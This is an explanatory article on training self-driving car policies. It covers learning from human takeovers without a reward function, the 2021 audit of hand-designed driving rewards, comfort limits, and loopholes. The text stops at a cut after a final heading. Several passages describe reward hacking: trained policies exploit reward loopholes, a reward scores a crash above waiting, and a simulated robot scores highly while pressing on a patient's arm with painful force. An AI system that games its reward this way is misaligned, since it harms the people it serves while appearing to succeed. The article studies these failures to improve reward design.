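# Learning to drive from human intent without a reward function

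## How a driving policy is trained, and what reward-free means

A self-driving car's policy is the rule that turns sensor readings into steering, throttle and braking. In most recent work, the policy is a trained neural network. The usual way to train one by trial and error is reinforcement learning. Engineers write a formula, called the reward function, that scores each moment of driving, and a program adjusts the network to maximise the total score. Other methods do without this formula and train the network on how people drive, when they take the wheel from the machine, and which of two manoeuvres they prefer. These methods try to recover human intent, meaning what those people want the car to do.

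One street scene shows how the approaches differ. A self-driving car comes up behind a parked delivery van that is blocking its lane on a two-way street, while another car approaches from the front. To get past the van, the self-driving car has to cross into the opposite lane, and it should do so only if the gap is long enough. Most drivers manage this without much thought, but few could say how long the gap has to be. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests a production driving system on such scenes in a category called "bypass", defined as an avoidance manoeuvre constrained by oncoming traffic.

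### States, actions and values

The vocabulary comes from the Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which time advances in steps. At each step the car is in a state *s*, which consists of its own position and speed, the van's position, and the oncoming car's distance and closing speed. (The car has only an observation, such as camera images and a speed reading, but driving papers often use "state" and "observation" loosely.) In that state the policy picks an action *a*. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) defines an action as three numbers, for steering, throttle and brake. The probability that the policy picks action *a* in state *s* is written π(*a* | *s*). The world then moves to the next state, *s*′, typically a tenth of a second later.

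The reward *r*(*s*, *a*) is the score for that single step. Added up over a drive, the rewards make the return, which training maximises. Later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, set the discount factor γ to 0.99 and run their driving simulators at ten steps a second in most of their tests. A point earned one second from now is then worth about 0.90 of a point today, and a point ten seconds away about 0.37. Waiting four seconds behind the van reduces the value of everything that comes afterwards by a third, so the discount factor affects how much the policy gains by waiting.

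The value function *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and then following the policy. For example, *Q* should be high for pulling out when the oncoming car is 150 metres away and very low for pulling out when it is 30 metres away, because the action is the same but the state is different. With an accurate *Q*, the car only has to take the action with the highest value in each state.

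Temporal-difference learning is the standard way to get there. It corrects the value of one step using the estimated value of the next:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

The maximum is over the actions *a*′ available to the car in the next state. When *Q* is a neural network, training reduces the squared difference between the two sides of the equation. The right side is the target, and it is usually computed with a slowly updated copy of the network so that it doesn't change abruptly.

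Suppose, using invented numbers, that passing the van takes two steps, pulling out and pulling back in. Each step carries a 1-point penalty for being in the wrong lane, the open road beyond is worth 10 points, and the discount factor is 0.99. Pulling back in is then worth −1 + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9, and pulling out is worth −1 + 0.99 × 8.9, or about 7.8. Waiting behind the van forever is worth 0, so the best policy is to pass. The open road affects the decision to pull out because its value is included in the value of each earlier step. If the wrong-lane penalty rises from 1 to 6, pulling out is worth about −2.1, and the best policy is to stay behind the van.

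The reward-free version of the update simply leaves out the first term:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

*HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) presents the two updates side by side, and Peng and colleagues also use the shortened one. In the van example, the open road's 10 now becomes 9.9 and then 9.8 as it passes back to earlier steps, with no penalty for the lane. The shortened update cannot produce the 10 itself. A network that gives zero to every action in every state satisfies the equation perfectly but has learned nothing about driving. The takeover methods therefore bring in values from outside the update, by marking a supervisor's actions as good and the actions the supervisor overrode as bad.

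### A score, a recording or a supervisor

Engineers who want to use a written score to train the car to pass the van have to decide in advance how much each part of the manoeuvre is worth. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained one of their policies on a weighted sum of five terms. Speed and distance travelled towards the goal raised the score, while collision damage, overlap with the pavement and overlap with the opposite lane lowered it. The last term makes sense on an empty road, but it also penalises the car for moving into the opposite lane to pass the van, which is what it should do. Whether the progress outweighs that penalty depends only on the weights.

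Scores vary from team to team. The one that Peng and colleagues describe for the simulator MetaDrive gives one point per metre of progress and up to a tenth of a point per step for speed. It also puts a weight of 5 on collisions, adds 10 points for arriving and subtracts 5 for leaving the road. It has no term for lane overlap, but it turns the progress and speed points negative when the car drives the wrong way, so the score depends heavily on whether the software counts a car beside the van as driving the wrong way. Scores of this sort can also fail through reward hacking, where the policy collects points in a way its designer did not want.

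Behavioural cloning trains a driving policy from recordings, without a reward function. A person drives while a computer logs the camera images and the driver's actions, and the network learns to reproduce the driver's action in each recorded state. The same recordings can also be used to infer a reward function that would explain the driving, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. Dosovitskiy and colleagues collected about 14 hours of human driving for their imitation-trained policy. With each observation and action, they stored one of four commands from the driver, meant to convey what the driver was trying to do, much as a turn signal does: follow the lane, go straight at the next intersection, turn left there, or turn right there. Passing a parked van has no command of its own and would presumably be recorded under "follow the lane". Another weakness of recordings is distribution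 shift, which means that a car that drifts slightly off the recorded path meets situations in which nobody showed it what to do.

With a supervisor, the car drives and a person sits ready to take over. Huang and colleagues compare this to a driving school, where the learner has the wheel and the instructor steps in when things go wrong. If the car starts to pull out in front of the oncoming vehicle, the supervisor takes control, brakes and waits. That one moment yields two pieces of information, namely what the car was about to do and what the person did in its place. In the set-up of Peng and colleagues the supervisor holds down a button while driving, and for as long as the button is down the system stores both actions, although only the human one reaches the simulated car. The action that the car carries out is therefore

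*a* = *I* · *a*(human) + (1 − *I*) · *a*(policy)

where *I* is 1 during a takeover and 0 otherwise. The steps with *I* = 0 go into the data as well. Huang and colleagues read a takeover as dissatisfaction and the absence of one as a sign that the person finds the car's behaviour acceptable.

### Intent and the evidence for it

Treating a lack of intervention as approval is convenient, but it is an assumption. Suppose a car has been standing behind a van for fifteen seconds and the supervisor has done nothing. The log is the same whether the supervisor approves of the caution, would have gone ten seconds ago but can't be bothered to take the wheel, or is looking at something else.

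Peng and colleagues have a tidy way of keeping intent and evidence apart. They define a hidden quantity *C*(*s*, *a*), which is 1 if an action violates the person's intention and 0 if it does not. The learner never sees *C*. What it sees comes from a person who makes two kinds of mistake. With a probability of at most ε the person's own action violates the intention, and with a probability of at most κ the policy does something unwanted and the person lets it pass. If ψ is the share of steps in which the human drives, the expected discounted number of violations during training is at most

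(κ + εψ) / (1 − γ)

For a supervisor who misses an unwanted action in 1% of steps, errs in 2% of their own steps and drives 30% of the time, the bound is 1.6 when γ is 0.99. It applies only to the shared driving, not to how the policy behaves without the supervisor. Nobody can determine ε and κ directly from a log, because *C* is hidden.

Several observations of real drivers suggest that neither error rate is small. Ren and colleagues, who work with road logs from Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai, note that drivers sometimes take over when the car's plan was reasonable, and sometimes start a necessary correction too late. When the correction is late, the bad decision appears earlier in the log than the takeover. *DRARL* (2025), a method for improving a policy from such events, is based on the finding that the root cause typically precedes the takeover. In the van scene, the error was pulling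 out, but the supervisor may not have reacted until the two cars were nose to nose.

People also take over for reasons that have little to do with mistakes. According to American Press' *Study Reveals How Drivers Really Use Automation* (2021), an MIT study of hands-free driving systems counted an average of 9.98 interventions per drive. The drivers intervened because they preferred to drive, not in response to danger. A learner that treated each intervention as a sign of a mistake would draw many wrong conclusions.

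Human takeovers have been measured more closely for robots than for cars. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight people supervise a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks and recorded about 200,000 steps. A poor current action was a weak predictor of when a person would step in. Takeovers tended to follow a stretch in which the robot had stopped making progress, and the corrections were often worse than what a well-trained policy would have done in the same state. If drivers behave similarly, a takeover behind the van is evidence about the last several seconds of driving, and the way the person then passes the van is one of several acceptable ways. Trained test staff may intervene more consistently. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) cautions that methods of this type need consistent interventions,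 which one cannot expect from an average driver.

### Two meanings of "reward-free"

"Reward-free" also has an older meaning that is easy to confuse with the one above. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) proposed a two-phase scheme. In the first phase, the learner explores its environment without a reward function. In the second, it receives one or more reward functions and must find a near-optimal policy for each using the data it has already collected. The scheme was intended for engineers who repeatedly revise a reward by trial and error and would otherwise have to collect new data each time. Preparing for any possible reward takes about *S* times as many trial runs as learning for one reward known in advance, where *S* is the number of distinct states in the environment.

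*InDRiVE* (Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) applies this idea to driving. The car first spends 500,000 steps, roughly 14 hours of simulated time, driving around a CARLA town with no task. Eight small networks each predict what will happen next, and the car receives an internal reward where their predictions disagree, which steers it towards situations the networks have not yet learned to predict. It then trains on a task reward for 10,000 steps, or about 17 minutes. Engineers wrote that reward by hand, as is usual, with terms for progress, speed, lane keeping, collisions, arrival and time.

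The exploring policy drove tolerably before it had seen any task reward, completing 75.7% of test drives in its training town and 73.2% in a town it had never visited. This is probably due in part to the rules for ending an episode. An episode ends when the car collides, leaves the road or crosses a lane marking, and since the internal reward is never negative, a car whose episode ends early loses any reward it would still have collected. After the short second phase, which trained it to avoid collisions, the policy completed 94.8% of drives in the unfamiliar town, compared with 88.4% for a system that had learned from the task reward throughout. These tests are simple (the car has three steering positions and no brake), but they show that exploration without a task can save work later.

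InDRiVE postpones the hand-designed reward but does not remove the need for it. Somebody still has to decide how heavily to penalize crossing the centre line beside a van. In the takeover work by Peng and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues, "reward-free" means that the learner receives no environmental reward at any stage. It learns from human actions and takeovers instead, and would have nothing to learn from without a person.

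### Simulators and measures

Most of this research happens in simulation because a half-trained policy on a public road would endanger people nearby. CARLA is an open-source simulator built on a commercial game engine, with detailed streets, pedestrians, changing weather and a choice of virtual sensors. It began with two towns, one with 2.9 kilometres of road for training and one with 1.4 kilometres for testing. Nearly a decade later, *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) still describes it as a standard platform for developing and comparing driving algorithms.

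*MetaDrive* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021) presents a simulator that gives up realistic images for speed and variety. It runs at up to 300 frames a second on an ordinary PC and assembles new road networks from blocks such as curves and intersections, so researchers can test a policy on roads it never saw in training. Its safety tasks scatter traffic cones and broken-down vehicles over the road, much like the case of the parked van. Peng and colleagues train on 50 MetaDrive scenes and test on 50 others, whereas in CARLA they train and test in the same town, so only a good MetaDrive score is evidence that the policy copes with new roads.

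Both simulators allow closed-loop tests, in which the policy's own actions change what it sees next. Four measures recur:

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Success rate | share of test drives that reach the destination |
| Route completion | distance covered as a share of the whole route |
| Collisions in training | crashes while the policy is still learning, a gauge of the danger to a supervisor on board |
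| Human share of steps | steps driven by the supervisor, divided by all steps in training |

People also designed these measures, and their choices affect how the van scene is scored. A car that waits behind the van until time runs out gets the same route completion as one that crashes into it. Dosovitskiy and colleagues counted a drive as successful if the car reached its goal within a time budget, even if it ignored speed limits and traffic lights. Khanzada and Kwon are far stricter. They fail a drive if the car crosses a lane marking or stands still for a minute, so both passing the van correctly and waiting behind it count as failures. These rules may do little harm in their own tests, where the traffic consists of moving cars controlled by the simulator, but they would be a poor test of the van scene. The human share also depends on the supervisor, since an impatient one produces a worse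 number than a patient one with the same car.

Peng and colleagues withhold all such measures from the learner, so they can rightly call their method "reward-free". They do tell their human supervisors the goal of the task and how the software computes success and route completion. The supervisors therefore know how the result will be scored when they decide when to take the wheel.

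## Errors in hand-designed driving rewards

Engineers who write a reward function have to express everything they care about in a drive as a single number. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined reward functions that researchers had designed and found serious faults in nearly all of them. Some were arithmetic errors that simple calculations would have revealed. Others had more to do with driving itself, which is unusually hard to score.

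### Why driving resists a single score

Knox and colleagues list several attributes of a drive: progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and the effects on everybody outside the car. A reward function needs a measure of each, and the obvious measure is often wrong. For example, if the reward scores progress as the share of the route covered, a taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway earns the same average as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Most people would much prefer the second service. Legal penalties are also hard to score, because the designer has to convert fines, hours lost in court and occasionally prison into the same unit of reward.

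Even collisions are hard to penalize well. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) point out in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* that the simplest formula, a fixed penalty, penalizes a low-speed scrape as much as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Some teams raise the penalty with the square of the car's speed. Others base it on the damage, which a simulator can report but a real car can hardly estimate.

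A reward designer also has to decide whose interests count. Passengers, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists and people who live along the road want different things, and driving habits vary from place to place. In the van scene, a passenger who is late for a train and the driver of the oncoming car may disagree about how long the gap should be.

Much of the value of a drive comes at its end, when the car either arrives or doesn't. A policy that makes ten decisions a second makes 12,000 in a twenty-minute drive. If its only reward is a single point at the end, that reward gives little information about which decisions mattered. Designers are therefore tempted to add intermediate rewards.

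There is no accepted way to test a reward once it is written. Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure a reward's agreement with the interests of the people affected. They report that designers usually train a policy, watch it drive and consider which part of the reward might have caused the behaviour they dislike. They suggest expressing every attribute in money, so that the terms can be added without weights. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Knox and colleagues do not build such a reward.

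### What passengers find comfortable

Designers can make many errors in specifying even a single attribute, such as comfort. They usually represent it by acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, and then have to set limits. *Influence of Pedestrian Collision Warning Systems on Driver Behavior* (2021) treats a forward or backward jerk of up to 1 m/s³ as comfortable, up to 2 m/s³ as acceptable and anything higher as "unsafe". *Development of a Connected and Automated Vehicle Longitudinal Control Model* (2020) uses the same two limits to evaluate a controller for a convoy of automated cars.

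Other sources give different limits for jerk. *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles* (de Winkel, Irmak and colleagues, 2023) cites a 1976 survey of public transport that put the limit at 2.94 m/s³ and a Swedish rail study that put the 50% comfort threshold for sideways jerk at 0.6 m/s³. An international standard for adaptive cruise control allows 2.5 or 5 m/s³, depending on speed, but gives no empirical basis for either.

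de Winkel and colleagues then asked people directly. They put 23 volunteers in a moving simulator with their eyes closed and gave each of them 136 short pushes, forwards, backwards and to the sides. Peak acceleration went up to 2 m/s² and peak jerk up to 15 m/s³. Discomfort rose with acceleration, as expected, but the volunteers found pushes with *higher* jerk more comfortable. The likely reason is that these pushes were over sooner. A smooth pulse that peaks at 1.1 m/s² lasts 0.86 seconds if its peak jerk is 8 m/s³, and only 0.46 seconds if it is 15. The simulator could move only about half a metre either way, so the result covers single brief pushes and may not hold for an hour of jerky driving. Still, a reward that charged for jerk alone would have put many of these pushes in the wrong order.

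Designers still cite the experiment in support of a jerk penalty. *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025) attributes to the experiment a strong linear correlation between jerk and perceived ride quality. Its reward function subtracts up to one point for acceleration and up to one more for jerk.

In a driving simulator in Leeds, 24 drivers rated three automated driving styles on a copy of a British road (Peng, Wei and colleagues, 2025, *User comfort and naturalness of automated driving*). Sideways and turning motion affected their ratings more than speeding up and braking did. The drivers also gave higher ratings when the car's speed and lane position were close to those of their own driving, so one set of limits is unlikely to suit everyone.

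Many designers leave comfort out of the reward, as Abouelazm and colleagues found in nine of the publications they reviewed. Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (2026) show in *Comfort by Construction* that this can lead to harsh driving. They trained simulated cars on simple rewards, such as for reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. The cars exceeded the limits of aggressive human driving on more than a quarter of their steps, and the worst jerk was about 46 times the limit. The cars avoided collisions by braking and swerving at the last moment.

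Rothenhäusler and colleagues argue that a comfort penalty would not eliminate such manoeuvres, because the best policy would still include them whenever the gain exceeded the penalty. They instead removed the uncomfortable actions from the policy's options. Comfort violations almost disappeared, but the share of cars reaching their goal fell from 98.7% to 96.9%, and the share colliding rose from 0.5% to 1.7%. With limits set for normal driving, the figures were 92.7% and 2.3%. They describe the loss in performance as small. More than tripling the collision rate seems a lot to accept for comfort, unless one shares their view that the original rate was low only because the cars swerved in ways no passenger would tolerate.

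### The 2021 audit and reward shaping

Knox and colleagues collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, published between 2017 and 2020. These were all the papers they could find at leading robotics and machine-learning venues, plus some from specialist driving venues. They studied ten closely and reconstructed the full reward for each, mostly by writing to the researchers. They then applied eight "sanity checks", four of which can establish that a reward is faulty. These four test for unsafe shaping, a wrong order of preference, too much tolerance of risk, and loopholes.

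Reward shaping means giving points for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, in addition to points for the outcomes people want. Thirteen of the 19 papers did this, and two more arguably did. Their rewards gave points for overtaking or keeping a distance from other cars, and took points away for leaving the middle of the lane, changing lanes or turning the steering wheel. These incentives are reasonable, but good driving sometimes requires acting against them. For instance, a penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from an erratic driver.

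One of the audited rewards, which Liang and colleagues published in 2018, adds the car's speed in km/h to the score at each step of a tenth of a second and subtracts 100 points if the car is in the opposite lane. A car passing the parked van at 60 km/h therefore loses 40 points per step. If passing takes four seconds, the car loses 1,600 points, which it could earn back in less than three seconds on the open road. However, the discount factor was 0.9 per step, so a point four seconds away is worth only about 0.015 of a point now. After discounting, the car loses about 394 points by passing the van and gains about 9 from the road beyond, no matter how long that road is. Waiting scores zero, so the best policy is to stay behind the van forever.

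Designers can avoid this kind of damage. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding a term of the form

γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

to the reward leaves the best policies unchanged. Φ can be any score that the designer attaches to a state, as long as it is zero once the drive is over. When the terms are added up over a drive, with the usual discounting, they cancel in pairs until only −Φ of the starting state remains. All drives from the same start shift by the same amount, which leaves their order as it was. A lane term of this type takes points away when the car pulls out and gives them back when it pulls in again. The CARLA reward of Dosovitskiy and colleagues comes close to this, because it scores the *change* in overlap with the opposite lane. The car loses 2 points at the start of the manoeuvre and regains them at the end.

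Eight of the ten rewards that Knox and colleagues studied closely contained shaping. None of these papers separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed such a guarantee. Only one, on a racing video game, mentioned a harmful effect. Its cars missed the best racing line because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

### A crash compared with a parked car

People find it hard to score drives consistently, but they can often say which of two drives is better, and the check on the order of preference uses these judgements. Knox and colleagues compared a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway with one in which the car never leaves its parking space, which anyone would prefer. The researchers could estimate both scores for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine gave the crash a higher score.

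| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| City streets, CARLA (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| City streets, CARLA (2018) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Racing video game (2018) | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Roundabout (2019) | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway (2019) | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| City streets, choice of manoeuvre (2020) | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| City streets, direct control (2020) | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
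| Intersection (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Crowd of pedestrians (2019) | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

These estimates leave out discounting and rest on assumptions about speed and route length, but most of the gaps are too wide for that to matter. They usually arise because the reward for progress far outweighs the penalty for a collision. The 2017 CARLA reward adds one point for each metre of progress but subtracts only 0.00002 of a point for total damage to the car. Under the 2018 reward by Liang and colleagues, a car loses 100 points for hitting another car, but earns that many in under 0.2 seconds of driving at 60 km/h.

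All nine rewards score a safe arrival above a crash. Training also discourages crashes to some extent, because a crash usually ends the drive and with it the chance to earn more reward. But most of the rewards wrongly score a drive that ends in a crash above never setting off. This error is less serious in the racing game, where a crash hurts nobody.

### The indifference test

The intersection and crowd rewards put the parked car above the crash, as they should. The next check asks how much risk they tolerate. Suppose a fraction *p* of drives arrive safely and the rest crash halfway. The indifference point is the value of *p* at which this gamble has the same expected return, *G*, as staying parked:

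*G*(parked) = *p* · *G*(arrive) + (1 − *p*) · *G*(crash)

Solving for the number of safe drives per crash gives

*p* / (1 − *p*) = [*G*(parked) − *G*(crash)] / [*G*(arrive) − *G*(parked)]

A safe drive covers the whole route, of length *L*, and a crash covers half of it, so

km per collision = (*p* / (1 − *p*) + ½) × *L*

A policy that crashes more often than this scores worse than a parked car, and one that crashes less often scores better.

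The simplest driving reward gives one point per kilometre and subtracts *C* points for a collision. On a route of *L* km, a safe drive scores *L*, a parked car scores 0 and a crash halfway scores *L*/2 − *C*. Driving therefore scores the same as staying parked when there are *C*/*L* − ½ safe drives per crash, which is one crash every *C* km whatever the length of the route. With *C* = 50, a car that crashes every 50 km scores the same as a parked car, and a car that crashes every 60 km scores better. If *C* is less than *L*/2, even a certain crash scores higher than staying parked.

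The intersection reward gives (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 1), or about 5.1 safe drives per crash, which is 0.11 km per collision on a 20-metre route. The crowd reward is stricter, since a collision subtracts 1,000 × (*v*² + 0.5) points, where *v* is the speed in metres per second. At the average speed of 1.35 m/s, that is about 2,326 points. The article lists the crash drive's score as −515.71, but the formula gives −2,342, which also fits the article's final result. That score works out to 25 safe drives per crash on a 40-metre route, or 1.02 km per collision. The figure is so low partly because a parked car loses 120 points by the time limit, so a risky drive scores well by comparison.

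People drive much more safely than any of the nine rewards requires. American drivers aged 16 and 17, the worst age group, drive about 75,000 km per police-reported collision, and drivers in their fifties do better still. Knox and colleagues multiplied the teenagers' collision rate by 37 to estimate the rate for drunk teenagers, which works out to one collision about every 2,000 km. Even the crowd reward, the strictest of the nine, would accept a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as these drunk teenagers.

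In the simplest reward, *C* would have to be 2,000 to match the drunk teenager and 75,000 to match the sober one. The MetaDrive reward described earlier gives one point per metre and has a weight of 5 on collisions, so its indifference point is one collision every five metres if its other terms are ignored. The comparison with people is rough because police records miss small bumps that a simulator would count, but it would take an enormous number of them to close a gap of 2,000 to 1.

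### Large penalties and cars that do not move

Designers have a reason to keep collision penalties low, because an untrained policy crashes often. If *C* is 75,000 and the policy crashes once per kilometre, it loses an average of 74,999 points per kilometre. It will then score best by staying parked, which teaches it nothing about driving.

There is some evidence that hand-designed rewards can make policies drive too cautiously. *DriveMind* (2025) describes policies trained with penalties alone, which learned to drive at close to zero speed. This is an extreme case, since those rewards gave no points for moving. In a more relevant case from the same paper, combining a reward for smooth driving with large safety penalties often led to comfortable but overly cautious driving.

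Knox and colleagues accept that a large penalty can leave training stuck in this way. They reply that engineers can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or use shaping openly and rigorously. A low penalty is a poor solution, because a level that gets a policy moving early in training is too lenient once the policy has improved. They suggest setting the true penalty at a level acceptable on real roads, starting training with a much smaller one, and raising it step by step to the true value. Because this shaping is temporary, it does not affect which policy is best in the end. They do not test this approach, and they leave open whether a policy can in practice learn from a reward that passes the checks.

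### Loopholes and warnings

A loophole is a flaw in the reward that makes reward hacking possible. In one well-known type, the learner moves in circles because it gains points for approaching the goal and loses none for moving away. To test a suspected loophole, an engineer can score a drive that contains the odd behaviour, change the drive just enough to remove it, and score it again. If the original scores higher, the reward encourages the behaviour.

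The roundabout reward from 2019 has a loophole when the car is stuck behind the parked van. It deducts one point per second of waiting, 10 points for a collision, and one point for moving more than two metres from the planned route. Colliding or leaving the route also ends the drive. If the van never moves, crashing into it loses fewer points than waiting for more than ten seconds, and veering off the route loses even fewer. Abouelazm and colleagues describe the same problem for any obstacle that blocks the road. It may not have come up in the original experiments. Knox and colleagues saw no catastrophic loopholes in the 19 papers, perhaps because the designers had noticed them during testing and adjusted the reward. The racing cars that kept to the middle of the track are a milder example.

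*Defining and characterizing reward gaming* (2022) shows mathematically that seemingly natural simplifications of a reward often allow reward hacking, so designers can't safely avoid these errors by leaving things out to keep the reward simple.

The remaining four checks only give a warning. One is for missing attributes, such as comfort, because a reward with no comfort term doesn't penalize a rough ride. Another is for redundant attributes. A reward that penalizes both collisions and repairs counts the same damage twice, but the designer can't simply drop either term, because collisions also injure people and repairs also cover ordinary wear.

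Another check is whether a paper describes its setup completely. Of the ten papers, only the one by Liang and colleagues fully stated its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a drive. Readers need the discount factor to tell that this reward keeps the car behind the van. The paper uses 0.9, but with 0.99 and enough open road ahead, the best policy is to pass.

### Tuning by trial and error

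Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward, and all had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained a policy, watched it drive, changed the weights or terms, and repeated this until they were satisfied. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 experts, 92% of whom had used trial and error for their most recent reward.

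Hand-tuned weights suit the scenes the designer happened to watch. If none of the test drives included a parked van, lane penalties of 1 and 100 may have looked equally good to the designer. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) therefore propose treating a written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted in the training scenes, rather than as a complete statement of the goal.

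Booth and colleagues tested how well experts design rewards by asking 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, to write one for a small grid game. Food is in one corner and water in another, and the aim is to be free of hunger for as many of 200 steps as possible. The player can eat only when not thirsty. The reward consisted of only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Participants also chose a learning algorithm and its settings, and they knew that the food and water could be in any two corners.

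When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the rewards led to the right behaviour, compared with only 47% when they were in opposite corners. One participant gave half a point for every step spent hungry but not thirsty. With the food far away, the best policy under this reward was to stay hungry and keep collecting half-points. Most participants judged how good each situation was on its own, and only 30% said anything about how points add up over time. Almost all participants (97%) used shaping, although the available algorithms could learn the game without it.

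Designers can also overfit a reward to a learning algorithm. Twenty-two participants had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts. Fifteen of them had discarded another reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. In a separate computer experiment, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well a policy learned from them, first with a discount factor of 0.99 and then with 0.8. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07, where 1 would mean they were identical. These results come from one toy game, but a driving reward has more terms and must cover many more situations, so there is little reason to expect designers to do better with it.

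Some trial and error is legitimate. Knox and colleagues do not object to tuning a shaping term that is separate from the true reward, or to changing the reward after a test drive has changed the designer's mind about what good driving is. Better test scenes would also help, but they are not easy to pick by intuition. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), a program proposes scenes likely to expose errors in a reward. The automated car crashed in one of these scenes, an almost empty road with two other cars that scored as easy on a standard measure of difficulty.

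### Practice since the audit

Three years after the audit, Abouelazm and colleagues found much the same practices. Most of the publications they reviewed simply added up the reward terms, and others used weights tuned by hand. None adjusted the reward to the driving context, such as the weather or the type of road. The only procedure they found for validating a reward was the set of eight checks, which they consider hard to carry out by hand in a domain as complex as driving. Instead of weights, they recommend rulebooks, which rank rules by priority so that no amount of progress can make up for a collision. One reviewed paper used a strict ranking but still needed thresholds set by hand.

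Weighted sums were still typical in 2025, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which also warns that too many terms make tuning harder and can pull the policy in conflicting directions. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists, among the terms in use, a small bonus for every step without a collision, which a parked car would also earn. The reward in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) resembles those in the audit. It adds up progress, speed, a penalty for leaving the middle of the lane, and a bonus or penalty at the end.

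*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, describes rewards learned from data now being used alongside hand-weighted ones. Language models have also begun to write reward code, though the results look similar to hand-designed rewards. For *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a language model wrote 200 rewards for a racing game, and staying near the centre line was among the ten most common types of term. In *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025), AI agents write rewards for driving tasks, and the best reward is chosen by the share of successful drives. This speeds up trial and error, but the result still depends on the scenes used and how success is defined.

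*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares such automated methods on simulated robots. Of 30 design choices, only four clearly improved the results. Some robots also scored highly despite alarming behaviour. One did well at scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. In walking and crawling tasks, nine trained policies earned over 75% of the available reward, but the two human raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then hand-wrote two simple programs that hopped backwards or rocked in place, and these earned about as much. The fault was therefore in the benchmark's own reward, and better training would not have fixed it.

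Researchers have made more progress on testing a reward before training on it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a measure of how closely a reward agrees with a person's preferences between sets of example behaviour. The measure extends the comparison of a crash with a parked car to many pairs and expresses the result as a number. According to the paper, this number may mislead designers if people's stated preferences differ from their actual ones.

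## Unforeseen traffic and the limits of a fixed reward

Sooner or later, a self-driving car will encounter a situation its engineers didn't anticipate and handle it badly. The cause may be the reward function, which people tend to blame, but it may also be the training scenes or the network. Each of these needs a different fix.

Under the 2018 reward by Liang and colleagues, waiting behind the parked van forever scores higher than passing it. Because this ranking is wrong, practice with more vans would only train the policy to wait more reliably. Another team may have a reward that favours passing but no parked vehicles in its training scenes, so its policy can't learn the manoeuvre. A third team may have a good reward and plenty of parked vans, but its policy still misjudges a van on a bend because the network learned behaviour that works only on straight roads.

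Engineers can often tell these failures apart by scoring two drives through the new scene with the reward, one bad and one good.

| Failure | What the engineers find | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong ranking | The bad drive scores higher | A different reward |
| Missing training | The good drive scores higher, but training had no such scene | More varied scenes |
| Poor generalisation | The good drive scores higher, and training had similar scenes | Longer training or a better network |

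Missing training and poor generalisation are hard to tell apart, because no two scenes are identical and someone has to decide which ones count as similar.

### Policies and planners

A trained policy turns observations into actions without computing a reward. An error in the reward therefore affects the car's driving only if it changed what the network learned in training. If the reward has a wrong value for driving through floodwater but no training scene was flooded, the error never affected the network. The car's behaviour in a flood then depends on how the network generalises from the scenes it was trained on.

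A planner compares possible manoeuvres while the car is driving and picks the one its formula ranks best. Because it applies the formula directly to the new scene, a wrong ranking immediately affects how the car drives.

Some systems combine the two. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, describes a trained policy with an optional search on top. The search samples several first actions from the policy, simulates each of them a few steps ahead, and scores them with the reward from training:

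score = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + … + γ^(*L*−1) *r*_(*L*−1) + γ^*L* *V*

Here *L* is the number of simulated steps and *V* is the estimated return from the point where the simulation stops. The car departs from the policy's preferred action only if an alternative beats it by a fixed margin. On nuPlan, a set of closed-loop tests built from real driving logs, the search raised the average score from 93.01 to 93.57 out of 100. The gain is small, and the search means that errors in the reward can again affect the car directly.

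### A car that never merges

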